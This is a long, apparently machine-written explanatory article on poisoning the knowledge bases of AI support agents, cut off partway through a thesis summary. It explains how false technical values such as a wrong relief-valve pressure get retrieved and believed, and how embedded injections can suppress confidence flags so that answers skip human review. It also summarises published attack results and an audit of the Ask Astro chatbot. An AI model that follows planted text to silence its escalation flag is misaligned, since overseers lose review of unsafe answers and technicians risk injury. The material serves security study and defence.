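# Poisoned knowledge bases that give false technical guidance and suppress confidence flags in AI support agents

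## Support agents that answer from documents, and the flag that calls a person

An AI support agent uses a large language model to answer questions from customers or technicians. It may also call tools, such as one that hands the case to a person. A language model on its own lacks a company's current manuals, prices and recall notices, so the company connects it to a store of documents called a knowledge base. The system fetches the relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These agents already do a good deal of routine support work. Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, has an average resolution rate of 76% across its customers, according to the vendor's own page, *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*.

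Wrong answers can cost money or injure someone, so many designers add a check that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer. The answer depends on what the documents contain, and in many designs the check does too. Anyone who can add or alter a document in the knowledge base may therefore be able to influence both. Researchers call this corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning, and the added or altered document is a poisoned document.

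Suppose a maker of industrial air compressors runs a support agent for field technicians. The true manual gives 10 bar as the setting for the relief valve, which vents air when tank pressure gets too high. Someone uploads a service bulletin that gives the setting as 13 bar. If a technician gets that figure from the agent and uses it, the pressure can rise 3 bar above the manufacturer's setting before the valve opens. The bulletin is false technical guidance, meaning a wrong value, step or warning that passes for genuine documentation.

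### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, short pieces that it will index and retrieve separately. It then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. AWS's *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, the documentation for Amazon's hosted version of the technique, gives a default chunk size of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), with breaks only between sentences. The index links each chunk to the document it came from, but the designer decides whether the model sees that link. The compressor manual may run to hundreds of pages, but the model will typically receive only a paragraph or two about relief valves, without the title page or revision history.

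Then a technician asks what pressure the relief valve should open at. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the retrieval step. An encoder turns the question into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the retriever scores its similarity to the embedding of every stored text, using either the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings or their dot product. The k texts with the highest scores are retrieved. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* gives a default of up to five chunks for k. With that setting, the bulletin can affect the answer only if it is among the five best matches.

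The similarity score does not measure truth. A false bulletin about relief valve settings scores well for the same reason as a true one: it is about relief valve settings. The score is also a poor guide to whether the knowledge base holds an answer. A retriever that simply returns the nearest passages will return something even when nothing relevant exists. In *ShopEase*, Tiwari and Kumar (2026) tested a customer-support agent on 2,632 queries, taking each query's policy category from the documents retrieved. Embedding matching put 85.37% of queries in the right category, against 55.74% for keyword matching. But 205 of the queries fitted no policy, and the embedding version recognised none of them, filing 125 under shipping. These results cover only retrieval and categorisation; Tiwari and Kumar did not measure how many of the 205 their separate escalation step would have caught.

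The whole process fits in one line, which Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write as:

a = G(q, R_k(q, K))

Here q is the user's question, K is the knowledge base, a collection of passages, and R is the retriever. R_k(q, K) is the set of k passages that R picks from K for that question. G is the generator, the language model that writes the answer a. The generator also receives a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. The formula omits this prompt because it stays the same from one question to the next. Commercial agents add more steps. Fin, for instance, rewrites the query first, rescores the retrieved passages before the model sees them, and validates the draft before sending it.

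*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines poisoning as adding a set of crafted documents to the original knowledge base while leaving the retriever and generator unchanged. Editing a genuine document has the same effect, since it replaces a true passage with a false one. Operators can test the model and the retriever carefully and find no fault, because both are working as designed on a collection that contains false information. Zhurekbay and colleagues list customer-support assistants among the systems at risk. Their attacker needs only the ability to get one short passage into the knowledge base, with no access to the model, the retriever or the user's session.

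### The review gate

The review gate is the rule and the code that decide whether to deliver a draft answer to the technician or hold it for human review. In its simplest form, the gate compares a confidence score c, which is supposed to measure how likely the answer is to be right, with a threshold t fixed in advance. If c is below t, the gate attaches a confidence flag and sends the answer to a human reviewer; otherwise the answer goes straight to the technician. With t at 0.8, the gate holds an answer scored 0.65 and delivers one scored 0.9.

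DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold t from the costs of errors and reviews. Delivering an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Holding it costs one review, whether or not the answer is right. The two are equal when p is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, so that value is the best threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a review, t should be 0.75. If a wrong relief valve setting costs fifty times as much as ten minutes of an engineer's time, t should be 0.98, and the agent will deliver very few answers on that subject without review.

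The derivation assumes calibration, meaning that among answers scored 0.9, nine in ten are correct. The two authors show that if scores are too high by a constant amount, the effective threshold drops by the same amount. If every score is inflated by 0.2, a gate set at 0.75 delivers answers whose real chance of being right is as low as 0.55. An attacker can therefore use text that raises c to get the same effect as lowering t, without changing the gate's settings. The authors also found overconfidence in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and test condition they examined, so some inflation is common even without an attacker.

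The decision to call a person can depend on more than the agent's confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates when the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Any one condition is enough, so the agent escalates an irreversible or over-budget action even when its confidence is high.

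Designers also differ on what sets the flag. It can be the answering model itself, as in Fin, whose model escalates when it cannot answer confidently. It can also be a separate scorer, such as the Escalation Router, another model in Fin, which the company says is more than 98% accurate. Ordinary code can also set the flag. In the design taught in freeCodeCamp's *How to build an AI support agent*, a plain Python routine chooses between escalating, declining and drafting an answer, without calling a language model at that point. One product can combine these methods. Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists a default behaviour, data-driven rules and natural-language guidance, all available to the same customer.

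### False content and embedded injection

The figure of 13 bar is false content, which is wrong information presented as fact. The model "believes" it only in the sense that it writes its answer as though the passage were true. An embedded injection, by contrast, is text inside a document that addresses the model as an instruction. In the compressor case, this would be a line meant to stop the agent from marking its answer as doubtful. The model can follow such a line without believing anything in it.

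A rough way to tell false technical guidance from text meant to suppress the confidence flag is to imagine a human technician reading the bulletin. The false setting would mislead the technician about as readily as it misleads the model. The line about how software should report its confidence would not change how the technician sets the valve, and might well make them wonder where the bulletin came from.

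Models accept claims in retrieved documents for different reasons than they follow instructions in them. Accepting claims is close to the purpose of RAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that models often follow a coherent, authoritative passage over what they learned in training, and that this is useful when the passage is more recent than the training data. When a compressor maker really does revise a setting, for example, it wants its support agent to give the new value.

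Language models can follow instructions planted in retrieved documents because they process instructions, question and retrieved passages as one run of text, and predict the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers can prevent this attack by using queries that keep commands separate from data. Language models have no such separation, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) named indirect prompt injection, the version that arrives through retrieved material, and gave it its first systematic treatment.

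OWASP, a software-security organisation, also treats the two problems separately. Its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first and gives data and model poisoning a separate entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The distinction is less clear in the research literature. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 42 of 64 attack papers under knowledge poisoning and only one under instructions carried in retrieved text. The gap is partly due to the survey sorting each paper by the point where the attacker first acts, so an attack that plants a document full of commands counts as poisoning.

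Nothing prevents one document from doing both jobs, and the formula helps to explain why the combination is worse than a false value alone. Suppose the model reports its own confidence along with its answer. Then the generator has two outputs:

(a, c) = G(q, R_k(q, K))

K is part of the input to both a and c. The bulletin's false setting affects a, its embedded injection affects c, and the gate then compares t with a number that the attacker has influenced. A separate scorer that reads the retrieved passages has the same weakness, though the injection must then also work on a second model. If code checks only the question and holds any that mentions a relief valve, the document cannot affect the flag.

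A long document may be split into several chunks, and the retriever may pick only one, so the model may not see the false value and the injection together. A short passage avoids this problem, and Zhurekbay and colleagues limit theirs to 100 words, well within a default chunk. A plausible false claim may also change c without an injection, by raising the model's confidence.

### Four steps to an unreviewed wrong answer

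For the technician to receive 13 bar with no human check, four things have to happen in sequence, and the chance of the whole is a product:

P(unreviewed wrong answer) = P(document admitted) × P(retrieved) × P(believed) × P(not flagged)

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it. P(retrieved) is the chance that the bulletin reaches the top k given that it is in the knowledge base, and P(not flagged) is the chance that the gate lets the answer through given that the model has adopted the false value. The conditions matter most at the gate. A company may know that its gate catches 60% of the agent's ordinary mistakes, but those tend to come from thin or missing documentation. That rate may not hold for false answers drawn from a confident, well-written bulletin.

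Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Say the bulletin is already in the knowledge base, so the first factor is 1. The retriever returns it for 90% of questions about the valve, the model adopts its figure half the time, and the gate misses 40% of the resulting wrong answers:

1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

Out of 100 technicians who ask, 45 would get a draft answer of 13 bar. The gate holds 27 of those drafts and 18 go out. If an embedded injection silences the gate completely, the last factor becomes 1, the product rises to 0.45, and all 45 wrong answers go out. The model makes no more mistakes than before, but two and a half times as many technicians set the valve wrong because no one reviews the drafts. An attacker gains more by silencing a better gate. If the gate had missed only 10% of wrong answers, the same injection would multiply the harm by ten.

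Published attack success rates usually cover only the middle of this chain. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for an effective poisoned text: the retriever must return it for the target question, and the model must produce the attacker's answer with that text as context. These conditions correspond to P(retrieved) and P(believed). Zhurekbay and colleagues also assume that the document is already in the knowledge base, and count an attack as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer. Because these tests assume admission and include no review gate, their success rates are comparable to the 0.45 in the compressor example. A company with a working upload check and review gate faces a lower risk than the published rates suggest.

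The chain also overstates how safe a flagged answer is, because a reviewer who checks the 13 bar figure by searching the same knowledge base will find the same bulletin.

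## How a poisoned document enters the knowledge base and reaches the model

Most support agents answer from a collection that strangers cannot freely edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes such collections as having limited write access and sources that the operator knows in advance. The protection this gives depends on the least restricted source that feeds the knowledge base. For example, a company can restrict who edits its manuals but also index a ticket system that accepts email from anyone.

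### Who can write to the knowledge base

An employee with an ordinary login can save a file to a shared folder, where the indexing software picks it up. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's own files. In the paper's fictional company, a saleswoman with no role in strategy saves a false sales report where the sales director's Copilot can find it. She needs no access to the director's other files. The folder's owner is the person most likely to notice a stray document, but file permissions only control who can read and write files, and nothing requires the owner to read new ones.

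An internal wiki is even easier to poison, because many companies let every employee edit most pages. Colleagues who follow a page can see a change and undo it, but a wrong figure still enters the index if the indexing software runs first. Public wikis have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

If a company automatically indexes its support tickets, an attacker needs no inside access, because anyone who can write to the help desk can put text into a ticket. The support worker who closes the ticket normally reads the thread, but mainly to see whether the customer's problem has gone away. They have little reason to ask whether a pressure setting quoted halfway down would be safe for other customers.

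If the knowledge base includes crawled web pages, an attacker can poison it by posting on a forum that the crawler visits or by publishing a website that it picks up. Forum moderators may delete false posts, but they do not work for the company and may not know that its support agent reads the forum.

The compressor maker may also import data sheets from its valve supplier. Poisoning that feed is harder because the attacker has to get into the supplier's systems or the delivery channel. The supplier's engineers would normally check the content, but the company receiving it may check little beyond the file format. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) lists compromised upstream sources, wiki edits and shared uploads as entry routes.

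A stolen account gives the attacker whatever write access its owner had. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, a security company's article about the same research, says that any identity that can save documents where the assistant indexes them is enough for the attack. The security team may catch a stolen account through an unusual login, but an insider who uploads a bulletin from their own desk leaves no such clue. An approval step will not help if the insider is also the approver.

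### The Ask Astro audit

Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that gives technical support for Astronomer, a tool for running data workflows in Apache Airflow. It takes in official documentation as well as GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and code that users submit to a public registry. The security firm Trail of Bits published its audit of the chatbot, *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, in July 2024.

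The auditors rated one of their four findings as high severity, an attack they call front-running. An attacker could use several fake accounts to post a whole discussion thread just before a scheduled import, then delete it as soon as the import finished. Forum moderators could no longer find the thread, but the chatbot would keep its copy because Ask Astro did not remove documents whose source had disappeared. Ask Astro skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, but otherwise treated community posts as being as authoritative as the official documentation.

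A second finding was a flaw in the code that joined each GitHub issue to its comments. It let an attacker forge entire threads, including the authors' names, which would have defeated the common practice of trusting community posts written by the vendor's own staff. The developers fixed the flaw. The remaining two findings could expose private documents or run up costs, but could not plant false answers.

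Trail of Bits found these weaknesses by examining the software and reports no attack on real users. The firm attributes the high-severity finding mainly to Ask Astro being a reference implementation, an example for other developers, which would not normally include content moderation. But it expects many developers to start from that example.

Ask Astro also had a reranker and a filter that removed irrelevant documents before the model wrote its answer. Neither would do much to stop a forged thread about an Airflow setting, because the thread is relevant to questions about that setting.

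### The retrieval condition

Once the document is in the knowledge base, it has to meet the first of the two conditions that Zou and colleagues set, the retrieval condition. A poisoned chunk p reaches the top k for a question q if:

s(q, p) > s_k(q, K)

Here s is the similarity score, and s_k(q, K) is the k-th highest score among the chunks already in the knowledge base K. If k is 5, the poisoned chunk only has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine chunk.

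An invented example shows how easily an ordinary bulletin can do this. Suppose an embedding has just three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns relief valves, pressure values and anything else. The technician's question about the relief valve setting has the embedding (3, 2, 0). The table gives the question's cosine similarity to six chunks.

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
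|---|---|---|
| False bulletin, 13 bar | (3, 2, 1) | 0.96 |
| Manual, relief valve settings, 10 bar | (3, 2, 2) | 0.87 |
| Manual, replacing the valve | (3, 0, 2) | 0.69 |
| Manual, testing the tank | (0, 3, 2) | 0.46 |
| Spare parts list | (1, 0, 2) | 0.37 |
| Warranty terms | (0, 1, 3) | 0.18 |

The bulletin ranks first because it covers little besides the valve setting, while the manual's paragraph also covers installation. To reach the top five, the bulletin only had to score higher than the warranty terms it replaced, so nobody had to tune its wording. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions without such clear meanings, and a large knowledge base may hold dozens of chunks about the same valve, which would raise the score needed to reach the top five.

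In one comparison, Zou and colleagues added five short passages for each target question, each stating the false answer with nothing added to help retrieval. These passages filled 48% of the top five retrieval results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They filled 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts, and 36% on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches. Repeating the question's wording in the passages raised the shares to 96%, 100% and 89%. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) similarly reports that text repeating the question reached 100% target exposure with one standard embedding retriever.

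Retrieval alone rarely changes the answer. When Zou and colleagues planted text containing only the question, the retriever returned it every time on Natural Questions, but the model gave the attacker's answer in 3% of cases. The text must also meet their generation condition, which requires it to lead the model to the false answer when it is the only context.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues first posted the PoisonedRAG attack in 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2025. Each poisoned text has one part designed to get it retrieved and another designed to make the model give the false answer. They tested the attack on 100 short factual questions from each of the three sets, with five poisoned texts per question and k set to 5. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever, read the knowledge base or query the model.

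| Question set | Texts in the knowledge base | Attack success rate with PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Across eight language models, attack success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. Checking answers by hand on Natural Questions gave similar figures, although GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

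A large knowledge base gives little protection by itself. The retriever selects texts by rank, so when five poisoned texts are among 2.7 million, the millions about other subjects hardly matter. With a knowledge base of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of targeted questions. It was also hard to spot from outside, because poisoned text turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted and changed none of the answers. An operator who tests the compressor agent on a random sample of questions could easily miss the one about the relief valve.

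The main weakness of the experiment is that it retrieved only five texts, the same as the number of poisoned ones. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were poisoned, so the model usually received little or nothing genuine. Korn argues that such tests measure whether a model follows the attacker's text, when the harder problem is weighing conflicting evidence. The original results support this concern. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 texts, at most a tenth of them poisoned, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. The attack also worked less often against an agent that could search in several steps, but its success rates of 52% to 72% are still far too high for safety instructions.

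In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on a shared benchmark, RAG Security Bench. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 62% of Natural Questions targets, even though the retriever returned its texts as reliably as before. The lower success rate was largely due to the model that wrote the poisoned texts. Zhang and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini to save money, and success rose to 84% when they switched to the stronger GPT-4.1. Attackers now have much better writing models than either.

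### Reworded questions

An attacker can rarely predict a technician's exact words. For example, a technician may ask what the relief valve should be set to or when it should lift. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five ways, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Confundo*. Four earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, lost a further 40–50% of their success when users reworded the question. Hu and colleagues planted one poisoned text per question, compared with five in Zou and colleagues' tests, and their main test set was questions about the Harry Potter books, where many passages share the same names and events. Both differences probably make retrieval less certain, and both make the test more like a company knowledge base, where many passages cover the same few machines.

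Rewording the question gives little protection when the attacker plans for it. Confundo, the attack the paper is named after, uses a small language model trained to write text that works for many versions of a question. Its success rate dropped by only 7%. Xu and colleagues list other methods that target a sample of likely questions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the exact question in advance.

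Zhang and colleagues found that existing attacks are also less effective in multi-turn chats, where the system often rewrites the latest question to include what the user said earlier. They attribute the drop to this rewriting.

### Chunking and reranking

PoisonedRAG's tests used short texts that the system indexed whole. When a system splits a longer bulletin into chunks, "relief valve" can end up in one chunk and the false value, "13 bar", in the next. The first chunk ranks well, but the second may rank too low to reach the model.

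Many systems then add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and scores the match more carefully. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chunking and reranking together on the same three question sets, and PoisonedRAG's success rate across six language models fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. With chunks of 128 characters, the best-matching chunk of a poisoned document typically kept 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question.

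But Nie and colleagues also built an attack that takes both steps into account, and it succeeded 89–96% of the time. Their attacker had the advantage of practising on an open-source reranker of the same type as the target's. Even so, it helped the attack that rerankers rank coherent passages that answer the question directly more highly, and a competently written false bulletin would also have these features.

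The experiment also used small chunks. The largest was 512 characters, or roughly 130 tokens, less than half of Amazon's default. A short bulletin is much more likely to stay in one piece at the default size, so operators can't rely on chunking to break it up. Hu and colleagues used chunks of 128 tokens and trained Confundo on randomly cut text so that at least one fragment would still contain the false answer. Confundo succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack.

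Reranking did much less in their test, where Confundo still succeeded 78% of the time. This is probably because their reranker reordered the retrieved chunks without discarding any, and order made little difference to the answer. The reranker that Nie and colleagues tested kept only the best few chunks. A reranker has to discard the poisoned chunk to keep it from the model, and it can do that only if genuine chunks match the question better.

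Some systems combine embeddings with keyword search. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the combination blocked every attack that planted two documents and used a search algorithm to tune their wording against the embedding model. Wording tuned to one scoring method may do poorly under another. A plain bulletin about relief valves avoids this problem because it also contains the right keywords. Confundo's texts reached the top results almost every time, even on a hybrid search engine.

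### Competing genuine documents

Genuine documents on the same subject reduce the risk. They can push the poisoned chunk out of the top k, and if it stays in, they give the model a correct answer to compare with it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding 5 or 30 correct texts for each target question. The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG and for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each poisoned text effective on its own.

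| Question set | Attack | No texts added | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AK | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |

These reductions are large, but a language model wrote the added texts to support the correct answer, and each text began with the exact target question, so it matched the question about as closely as the poison did. Real manuals are seldom written that way. With the original Natural Questions collection, the system retrieved only one passage containing the correct answer for most questions, and a manual that gives the relief valve setting once is closer to that case. A company could add several correct entries for each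 of its most dangerous settings, but it would have to update all the entries for a setting whenever that setting changed.

Attackers also compete with each other for places among the retrieved texts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had rival attackers promote different wrong answers to the same question. Black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 74% to 8% because most of its texts no longer reached the model. The user can still get a wrong answer if a rival's texts take their place.

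When a true and a false document both reach the model, the user may see the conflict. In the sales report case that RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe, the false report alone failed to deceive the director, because Copilot presented the figures from both reports and linked to each. A technician who sees both 10 bar and 13 bar has a reason to call someone before touching the valve. If the agent gives only one figure, the technician's safety depends on which passage the model used.

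## How false technical guidance replaces the correct answer

When the model receives both the manual's 10 bar and the bulletin's 13 bar, the rest of the retrieved text and what the model learned in training can help it choose the true figure. Training protects well-known facts much better than one manufacturer's valve setting. How much the genuine text helps depends on the kind of false claim.

### Retrieved text against the model's memory

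During training, a language model stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The model sometimes answers from this knowledge even when a retrieved passage contradicts it.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, tested this with 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. They changed the right answer to a wrong one in genuine documents and mixed the altered documents with authentic ones. They repeated the test after adding an authoritative institution's endorsement and a recent date to the altered documents. The table shows how often three OpenAI models gave the wrong answer.

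| Model | Share of documents that were authentic | Answer changed only | Endorsement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 16.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

With three authentic documents for every altered one, GPT-4o almost always gave the right answer. The endorsement raised its error rate from 2.5% to 46.1%, even though the model probably knew the answer and most of its documents supported it. ("Probably" because the researchers chose the questions by testing GPT-3.5 and assumed that later models knew the same facts.)

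The relief valve setting on one maker's compressor may appear only in a single manual that was never on the public web, and next year's compressor may have another setting. A model may have learned roughly what pressures such machines run at, so 130 bar would look out of place, but it has little basis for choosing 10 bar over 13. The same goes for the tightening torque of a particular bolt or the order of steps for resetting a controller. An operator can get an idea of how much the model has learned by asking it the same questions with retrieval switched off.

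A rough sum shows how much this matters. Suppose a model weighed evidence as a statistician would:

odds after reading = odds from memory × weight of the passage

For a well-known fact, the odds in favor of the true answer might be 10,000 to 1 from the model's memory alone. A convincing false passage that shifts the odds by a factor of 100 still leaves them at 100 to 1 for the true answer. For the valve setting, the odds from memory are about 1 to 1, so the same passage makes them 100 to 1 in favor of 13 bar. An equally convincing passage from the manual would be needed to make them even again. Language models don't weigh evidence this precisely, but the example shows why attack success rates on general-knowledge questions may understate the risk to a company's own technical values.

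Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested search agents, which run several searches before answering, on questions that models rarely get right. The larger of the two models answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly from a clean collection. When the researchers put one false document directly into the search results, the agents gave exactly the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, and accuracy fell to almost zero. When the false document was only available in the collection, among more than 100,000 clean ones, the larger model gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of questions.

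The agents searched less after reading the false document, though more searching could have exposed it. They also began looking for support for the document's answer, and often gave that answer even when they found none. A support agent that can search the knowledge base repeatedly may not use that ability to check what it has already found.

### Four kinds of false claim

The simplest poisoned texts, such as PoisonedRAG's, state the wrong answer as fact and don't mention the right one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG with the attacker limited to one text per question instead of five. Its success rate ranged from 52% to 83% across four OpenAI models and the usual three question sets.

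The CorruptRAG attack presents the wrong answer as an update, using a text that mentions the right answer but treats it as out of date. With one such text per question, it succeeded 84–98% of the time on the same models and question sets. Unlike a bare assertion, a supposed update accounts for the genuine documents that contradict it, since older documents would still give the old answer if it had really changed. When the model received more correct evidence on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while that of the original version of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80%.

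An attacker can also invent an authority. AuthChain, an attack by Chang and colleagues, combines an institutional endorsement with a passage that covers every person, thing and relationship in the question. With only one document per question, it achieved average success rates across six models of 78% on Natural Questions, 82% on MS-MARCO and 87% on HotpotQA.

The researchers also tested the two parts of AuthChain separately. On HotpotQA, the retriever found both parts 99% of the time, so differences in success mostly reflect how the text affected the model's answers. The endorsement succeeded more often than the other part on all six models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. This comparison doesn't work on the other two question sets because the retriever found the endorsement text much less often.

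AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of related discussion came before the target question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier discussion may have contained evidence for the right answer. This is encouraging for support agents, since technicians often describe a problem over several messages, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

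DenialRAG, an attack that Zhurekbay and colleagues published in August 2026, uses passages of up to 100 words that give the wrong answer and then dismiss the right one, for example as a counting error in older sources. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided mentioning the right answer or treated it only indirectly, which Zhurekbay and colleagues attribute to concern about triggering the model's memory of it.

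The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version on four models. Without the denial, the average success rate fell from 79% to 59% on Natural Questions, from 77% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 70% to 52% on MS-MARCO. A vaguer correction that didn't name the right answer lowered success by 7 to 12 points. The researchers think this is because a vague correction isn't linked to the particular answer the model would otherwise give.

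Attackers can combine these claims. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a supposed update with a list of invented authorities and reached success rates of 61–91% on four small models. It did at least as well as all four rival attacks in every comparison, and led by up to 11 points. These margins are not very reliable, because the researchers ran each attack once, on samples of questions that may have differed. The knowledge base for Natural Questions also held fewer than 130 genuine passages.

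The same results show that retrieval rank is a poor guide to whether a model will accept a poisoned text. On Natural Questions, a poisoned text ranked first for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG test, but the attack changed only 30–46% of the answers. In the ToxicRAG test, a poisoned text ranked first for only 47% of questions, yet the attack changed 86–91% of the answers.

### Results across eight models

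Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other attacks on eight models. The other attacks were PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, the reworded version of CorruptRAG, and an embedded injection, which directs the model to give the attacker's answer and makes no factual case for it. Each attack used one document per question and 100 questions from each of the three sets, and the model received five passages. The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives success rates with no defence in place, averaged over the three sets.

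| Model | Bare assertion (PoisonedRAG) | Invented authority (AuthChain) | Supposed update (CorruptRAG) | Denial (DenialRAG) | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
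| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

The most successful attack varies by model. It is DenialRAG on Mistral-7B, direct instruction on GPT-5.2 and CorruptRAG on GPT-5.5. A company that tests its support agent against only one attack could badly misjudge the risk. On GPT-5.5, for instance, DenialRAG succeeds 40% of the time, while CorruptRAG's supposed update succeeds about twice as often.

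Stronger models resist these attacks better on average, but how much better depends on the type of false claim. DenialRAG's success rate fell from 84% on the four cheaper models to 53% on the four that the researchers class as frontier models, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 77% to 65%. Zhurekbay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a well-informed model can check DenialRAG's denials against what it learned in training, but not CorruptRAG's supposed updates, which concern later events.

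Newer models aren't always safer. Every attack in the table succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted most attacks better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG still changed 91% of its answers on HotpotQA.

If the drop for DenialRAG does come from better memory, that memory may not help with questions about a company's own settings. A frontier model that knows far more about films and geography than its predecessor may know no more about a particular compressor. The experiment doesn't test this, since all its questions came from public question sets.

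Adding clean passages did little to weaken DenialRAG. On Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, its success rate stayed between 83% and 93% whether the poisoned passage appeared alone or with 19 clean ones. The poisoned passage's position among the others also made little difference.

All these rates use the same lenient scoring as PoisonedRAG, so a response that mentions the wrong answer only to reject it still counts as a successful attack. For a technician, "set it to 13 bar" is very different from "one bulletin gives 13 bar, but the manual gives 10".

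### The UK building standards study

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), used a much stricter rule on material closer to a technical manual. The attack targeted a system that answers questions about the Approved Documents, the UK government's guidance on building regulations. These documents are full of values that a reader can check, such as stair widths, barrier heights and periods of fire resistance.

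The system used LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves chunks of text. LightRAG also builds a graph of the things the documents mention and the relations between them, with a short description of each. The main knowledge base held two volumes, split into 850 chunks. DeepSeek-V4-flash or its slightly updated successor wrote the answers.

He wrote 150 questions, 93 of them about provisions that bear directly on life safety, and fixed both the questions and the predictions before the first attack. The system answered each question three times. An attack on an answer succeeded only if all three of these conditions held:

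- The answer contained none of the required correct values.
- The answer contained the attacker's value.
- The system did not refuse to answer.

The attack on a question then counted as successful if it succeeded in at least two of the three answers.

#### Text and graph attacks

The text attack followed PoisonedRAG, using passages written in the style of a regulation. With five passages per question, it succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). Success rose with the number of passages. Answers still cited genuine sources, but the poisoned share of cited sources grew from about 22% with one planted passage to about 42% with five. Better retrieval does not explain the rise in success, because even a single planted passage appeared among the sources of every poisoned answer.

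The strict success rate leaves out much of the damage, because an answer without the correct value is a problem for a builder even if it doesn't contain the attacker's value. With five passages, only about a quarter of the answers met all three conditions for success, but about 60% lacked the correct value.

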